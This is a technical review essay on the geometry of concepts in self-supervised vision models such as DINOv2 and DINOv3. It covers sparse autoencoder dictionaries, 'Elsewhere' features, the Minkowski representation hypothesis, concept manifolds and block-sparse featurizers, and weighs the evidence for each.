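The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis assumes that each concept has a single direction and that these directions are nearly orthogonal. In the 32,000-atom dictionary that Fel and colleagues learned from DINOv2-B with an archetypal SAE, many atoms point in similar or opposite directions, though some of this overlap probably comes from the SAE rather than the model. The case against one direction per concept is stronger, because a single direction cannot represent a quantity such as an angle, which takes at least two linear filters to read.

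### The geometry of the DINOv2 dictionary

Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary's atoms with random directions and with the set they had optimised to spread as evenly as possible. Most pairs of atoms were nearly orthogonal, but large positive and negative cosines were more common than in either comparison set, and some atoms formed tight clusters. The atoms were therefore further from the ideal even spread than random directions are.

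Some pairs of atoms pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and many of these represented opposites, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. One such pair is enough to raise the coherence to nearly 1, because coherence is based on absolute cosines. But the pair can represent a single linear concept. The SAE's codes cannot be negative, so it needs one atom to move the embedding towards white and another to move it towards black.

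The atoms also used some dimensions far more than others. The singular values of the dictionary measure how far all the atoms together extend along each of 768 perpendicular axes. If the atoms were spread evenly, every singular value would be about $\sqrt{32{,}000/768} \approx 6.5$. In the learned dictionary, the values start higher and fall quickly. This unevenness partly repeats the result about cosines, because the singular values determine the average squared cosine between atoms, as in the derivation of the Welch bound. For example, if the atoms evenly filled only 100 dimensions, a typical cosine would be 0.1 instead of 0.036.

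Most atoms were active on few tokens, and the rarest tended to be the strongest when active. Three atoms were weakly active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a token lies at the left, right or bottom of the image. Sparse coding works best for concepts that are usually absent, so it is less suited to position, which every patch has.

Atoms that were often active together were only slightly more likely to point in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.28. Fel and colleagues suspect that any linear method that reconstructs embeddings well would produce some positive correlation, so this one may reflect little about DINOv2. The correlation could also be weak because an SAE with about eight active atoms per token gains little from using two similar atoms at once, even if the model represents related concepts along similar directions.

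### How much of the geometry comes from the SAE

The training method makes atoms tend to crowd together for several reasons. If the embeddings form a stretched cloud, the archetypal SAE's atoms, which must be weighted averages of embeddings, mostly lie along the cloud's long axes. The squared-error loss has a similar effect even when atoms don't have to be averages, because reconstructing high-variance directions reduces the error more. Fel and colleagues suggest uneven variance as a possible cause of the crowding. If an SAE were trained on random vectors with nearly all their variance in 100 dimensions, most of its atoms would lie in those dimensions and have typical cosines of about 0.1, even though the data contained no concepts.

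The comparisons with random and optimised directions do not test this explanation, because both sets spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. Fel and colleagues compared co-activation with a random matrix of the same sparsity and a shuffled version of the real matrix. These comparisons show that co-activation is not random, but they do not involve the atoms' directions. A better control would be to train the same SAE on random vectors with the same covariance as DINOv2's embeddings. Training an SAE with unconstrained atoms would isolate the effect of requiring atoms to be weighted averages. That requirement is probably not the only cause of high coherence, because the unconstrained TopK SAEs of Chiaburu and colleagues also had high coherence.

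Selection can also make atoms look similar. Fel and colleagues ranked atoms by their importance for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. The top 50 atoms for segmentation all responded to the borders of objects, and many of those for depth responded to perspective lines, shadows or changes in texture. The 100 most important atoms for each task were more similar to one another than randomly chosen atoms. But an atom's importance depends on its inner product with the task probe's weight vectors, so the ranking favours atoms that overlap with the same few vectors. Two atoms that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same vector, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of 0.25 with each other.

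Fel and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the linear representation hypothesis, and they present their conclusions as conditional on their dictionary, probes and datasets. The geometry shows that this SAE did not learn a set of nearly orthogonal atoms, which leaves open how concepts are arranged in DINOv2 itself.

### "Elsewhere" features

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important atoms was active almost everywhere except on the animal. These "Elsewhere" features disappear when the animal is removed from the image, so they are not background detectors.

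Fel and colleagues tested this by randomly hiding parts of an image, with 8,000 masked versions for each explanation. For every region, they averaged the atom's activity over the versions in which that region was visible. The animal mattered most, although the atom was active on other patches. Attention makes this possible by carrying information from the animal's patches to the rest of the image. The classifier can use this information because its input includes the average of all the patch embeddings.

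An ordinary heatmap of such an atom is misleading because it shows where the atom is active, not what makes it active. If the heatmap highlights the grass around a rabbit, a reader could conclude that the classifier relies on grass, when the evidence comes from the rabbit. Similarly, if the atom were scored against labels for individual patches, every activation of a rabbit "Elsewhere" feature would be a false positive, although the atom depends on a rabbit being in the picture.

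Fel and colleagues interpret the "Elsewhere" features as a kind of negation, meaning that the object is in the image but not in this patch. Their conference version also mentions a simpler possibility, that evidence for the object is spread over the other tokens. The SAE could then make this evidence look like negation. On the rabbit itself, more specific atoms for ears or fur may already account for the information and leave the general atom inactive, which would be a case of absorption. Under either interpretation, an "Elsewhere" feature can still be a single direction, but it challenges the assumption that a patch embedding describes only its own patch.

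### From attention heads to sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose replacing unlimited directions with mixtures of fixed points, an idea they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It starts from how attention works:

1. For each token, an attention head averages value vectors, one from every token, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.
2. The head's output therefore lies in the convex hull of the value vectors.
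3. The layer multiplies each head's output by a matrix, which turns the convex hull into another convex hull, and adds the results.

The output for one token is therefore

$$y = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{h,j}\, W_h v_{h,j}, \qquad \alpha_{h,j} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{h,j} = 1,$$

where $v_{h,j}$ is the value vector that head $h$ computes for token $j$, $\alpha_{h,j}$ is its weight, and $W_h$ is the head's output matrix. The set of all sums that take one point from each of several sets is their Minkowski sum, which gives the hypothesis its name.

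The hypothesis extends this structure to whole embeddings. It says that there are groups of fixed points, called archetypes, and that an embedding is a sum of weighted averages from a few of these groups. One group might contain kinds of animal and another colours. Suppose the animal group has fox at $(0, 0)$ and rabbit at $(4, 0)$, and the colour group has white at $(0, 0)$ and brown at $(1, 2)$. A token that is 75% rabbit and 50% brown has the embedding

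$$0.75\,(4, 0) + 0.5\,(1, 2) = (3.5, 1).$$

All possible embeddings lie in a parallelogram with corners at $(0, 0)$, $(4, 0)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(5, 2)$. If every token used exactly one archetype from each group, only the corners would be possible, and the embeddings would have the linear factorization described earlier. The hypothesis also allows the points in between, and it limits how far an embedding can move toward a concept. It can also account for concepts that are always present, such as position.

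The argument is weakest where it moves from attention to the whole embedding. Fel and colleagues prove that attention outputs lie in a Minkowski sum, but they don't prove that the embeddings do. The archetypes are supposed to be fixed, but the value vectors are computed from each image's tokens and so change from image to image. After attention, the layer also adds the attention output to the previous embedding and applies a nonlinear feedforward network.

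They also prove that the outputs fill the whole Minkowski sum if every head can produce any set of weights. A head in DINOv2-B cannot, because it computes the weights for 261 tokens from a query with only 64 dimensions. Its outputs might still fill the convex hull, but the proof does not establish this.

### Evidence for the Minkowski hypothesis

Fel and colleagues wanted to explain why, when they coloured each patch of an image by the three main axes of variation among its tokens, the colours changed smoothly and followed the outlines of objects. Position alone did not seem to explain this. Linear classifiers could read a patch's exact position up to about layer 8, but by the final layers the position information occupied only about two dimensions. The smooth pattern also remained after the researchers projected out the classifiers' weight vectors. However, these vectors are filters, and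 projecting out a filter can leave much of the concept in the embedding. Neighbouring patches also tend to look alike, which would produce smooth changes without any archetypes.

They report three further results that fit the hypothesis, all from DINOv2-B's last layer:

- A straight line between two tokens quickly moved away from the real embeddings, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to them.
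- Ten archetypes per image, combined as weighted averages, reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the SAE did.
- After clustering, the archetypes formed groups that tended to be active together. The conference version by Fel and colleagues makes such groups a formal condition of the hypothesis.

The result about paths is poor evidence for a Minkowski sum. A path through real tokens stays close to real tokens by construction. A Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The result fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different groups of archetypes, or if large parts of the sum contain no real embeddings.

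The comparison with the SAE gives the archetypes an advantage, because the method chose ten new ones for each image, while the SAE used the same dictionary for all images. Weighted averages of ten points span at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components would reconstruct the tokens at least as well. The result therefore shows mainly that the tokens of one image vary in few dimensions. If the archetypes were almost as accurate as PCA, despite allowing only weighted averages, that would be evidence for the hypothesis.

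The finding of groups is the most specific of the three results, but clustering can make weak structure look like clear blocks, and the co-activation matrix of the SAE's atoms showed no clear groups. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

### Filters and steering with archetypes

Filters would still work if the hypothesis were true. In the example, the filter $(0.25, -0.125)$ returns 1 for rabbit and 0 for brown. For $(3.5, 1)$, it returns 0.75, the share of rabbit. But no filter can recover the shares if a group has too many archetypes for its dimensions. For example, if four archetypes are at the corners of a square, the centre could be an equal mixture of either pair of opposite corners.

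Steering would have a natural limit. Adding the full step from fox to rabbit to the example embedding gives $(7.5, 1)$, which would be 175% rabbit and lies outside the parallelogram. The correct edit adds only the missing quarter of that step, which gives $(4.5, 1)$. Fel and colleagues suggest that this limit explains why the effect of steering often levels off or reverses when the added vector is large. The linear hypothesis could also explain this, since there is a limit to how furry an animal can be, and a very large step would again produce an embedding unlike any from a real image.

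If the hypothesis holds, the embeddings of one layer are not enough to identify the groups. A rectangle, for example, is the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment. But the horizontal segment is also the sum of two shorter ones, so the same rectangle could come from two groups or three. Fel and colleagues propose using attention weights and the outputs of individual heads to find the right decomposition.

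### Concept manifolds

A concept manifold is a curve or surface in embedding space along which a concept varies. Suppose a network stores the orientation $\theta$ of an edge as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, which is a point on a circle. The filter $(1, 0)$ returns $\cos\theta$, which is the same for 60 degrees and −60 degrees. Any other single filter also returns the same value for some pairs of angles. Two filters together determine $\theta$, but no single direction increases $\theta$ everywhere, because the direction of increase changes along the circle.

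An SAE can represent the circle exactly with four atoms along the positive and negative axes, two of them active at a time. It can also give each stretch of the circle its own atom. The table shows the results for evenly spaced atoms of length one.

| Atoms | Active at a time | Variance explained | Cosine between neighbouring atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 98% | 0.87 |
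| 24 | 1 | 99.4% | 0.97 |

Sparsity favours many atoms for the same reason that it can favour a single atom for fur and grass together. The twelve-atom solution also shares several properties with the DINOv2 dictionary. Its neighbouring atoms are similar, every atom has an exact opposite, and similar atoms are never active together. Manifolds could therefore explain part of the dictionary's geometry, although uneven variance could also explain it.

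*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three outcomes. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it. It shatters the manifold if different atoms represent different stretches. It dilutes the manifold if many overlapping atoms are active at once and no small group is enough. The researchers prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a manifold that lies in the span of $k$ atoms if the reconstruction error is low and the coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$. This coherence bound is a rearrangement of the earlier condition for recovering a sparse code. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the coherence must be below 1/3, so the guarantee does not cover a dictionary with opposite atoms.

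One test used 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs with 512 atoms captured the manifolds best when about four atoms were active. With fewer active atoms, the manifolds shattered, and with more, they became diluted.

They then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and examined concepts such as years, temperatures and days of the week. Reconstructing a manifold took many more atoms than it had dimensions, so the researchers classify the result as dilution. Many of the atoms for years responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The cosine between atoms was a poor guide to which ones belonged to the same manifold. Statistics on which atoms were active together or excluded each other worked better, though that comparison used only nine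 atoms from three manifolds.

This could also explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different atoms, since a circle can be divided in many equally good ways. The experiments did not include a vision model.

### Blocks of directions in DINOv3

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose an alternative that treats a small group of directions as one unit. Their block-sparse featurizer reconstructs an embedding as

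$$\hat x = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g,$$

where each $D_g$ contains $b$ directions, $z_g$ contains their $b$ codes, and $S$ is the set of active blocks. In two of the three versions, the encoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest code vectors. The length of $z_g$ measures how present the concept is, and the direction of $z_g$ shows where the embedding lies on the concept's manifold. With $b = 1$, this is close to an ordinary SAE, except that the codes can be negative.

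On artificial sums of known manifolds, a single block explained 93% to 97% of the variance of the manifold it matched best, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. The scoring method probably accounts for part of this gap, because one direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle, even if the SAE represents the circle well with several atoms.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, a trained convolutional network, are one example. Individual neurons and SAE atoms each responded to a narrow range of orientations, while a single block stayed active for all of them. As the orientation made one full turn, the block's output traced a curve more complicated than a circle, combining loops that went around once, twice and three times. Together these loops explained 89% of the output's variance, and each needs its own two dimensions.

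For DINOv3, a newer self-supervised model, the researchers measured how many bits it takes to describe an embedding with a given accuracy. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance because errors of that size barely affected classification and segmentation, though depth estimation tolerated only about 10%. Blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and the best block size was between two and four.

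Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to identify the active directions. Choosing 32 active directions from 32,768 takes about 362 bits. If the same directions are grouped into blocks of four, choosing eight blocks from 8,192 takes about 89 bits. This saving is useful only if the directions in a block are needed together. Otherwise, the blocks would use bits on unnecessary codes or leave larger errors.

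The researchers also measured how many dimensions each block used by calculating its stable rank. This is the total squared size of the block's codes divided by the squared size along their strongest direction. The average stable rank levelled off at about three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. This suggests that many of DINOv3's concepts need more than one direction, but a block could also combine several one-dimensional concepts that often occur together. Training the same method on artificial data with only one-dimensional concepts would show how often this happens.

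Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single directions did. With 64 active blocks, maps of where concepts appeared in an image were about five times smoother when each block had four directions instead of one. Some of this smoothness is expected, because a block stays active where an SAE would switch from one atom to another.

In a controlled test, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving the light source around them. One block's activity followed the amount of light on the object at every height of the light source, and another followed the amount of shadow. Both patterns held for all twelve objects, so they did not depend on one shape. This result shows that a block can track a physical property, but because brightness is a single quantity, the test does not show that several directions are needed to represent it.

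### What linear maps can still do

A curved manifold may still lie in a flat subspace, which linear maps can isolate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* and *Structuring Sparsity* both assume that every manifold lies in a subspace of few dimensions. Under this assumption, the embedding is still a sum of directions, with several directions for each concept.

The condition for an exact filter extends to this case. Let $V$ be the subspace that contains the concept's manifold and $U$ the span of everything else that varies. A linear map can return the point on the manifold exactly, whatever else is present, if and only if $V$ and $U$ have only the zero vector in common. Suppose the orientation lies on a circle in the first two dimensions and grass lies along $(1, 0, 1)$. The embedding is

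$$x = (\cos\theta + \beta,\; \sin\theta,\; \beta).$$

The filter $(1, 0, -1)$ returns $\cos\theta$ and the filter $(0, 1, 0)$ returns $\sin\theta$, and the grass affects neither value. A nonlinear step then converts the two numbers into an angle.

This reply works well for reading concepts but less well for steering. Moving in a straight line from 0 to 180 degrees passes through the centre of the circle, where the embedding contains no orientation. An edit that changes only the angle has to rotate the embedding within the plane. Adding the difference between a fixed target and the current point can still steer the embedding to that target, but this difference depends on the starting angle.

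The reply also depends on the subspace being small. A curve has one intrinsic dimension, but it can bend through many dimensions of the embedding, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 illustrate. If the subspaces of all concepts together need more than the 768 dimensions of a DINOv2-B embedding, linear maps cannot isolate every concept, and a decoder has to rely on sparsity, as it does for single directions in superposition.

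Different concepts can be nearly orthogonal even if each needs several directions. Uselis and colleagues measured low cosines between different concepts, which is compatible with this because their method did not require the positions or colours to lie along one line.
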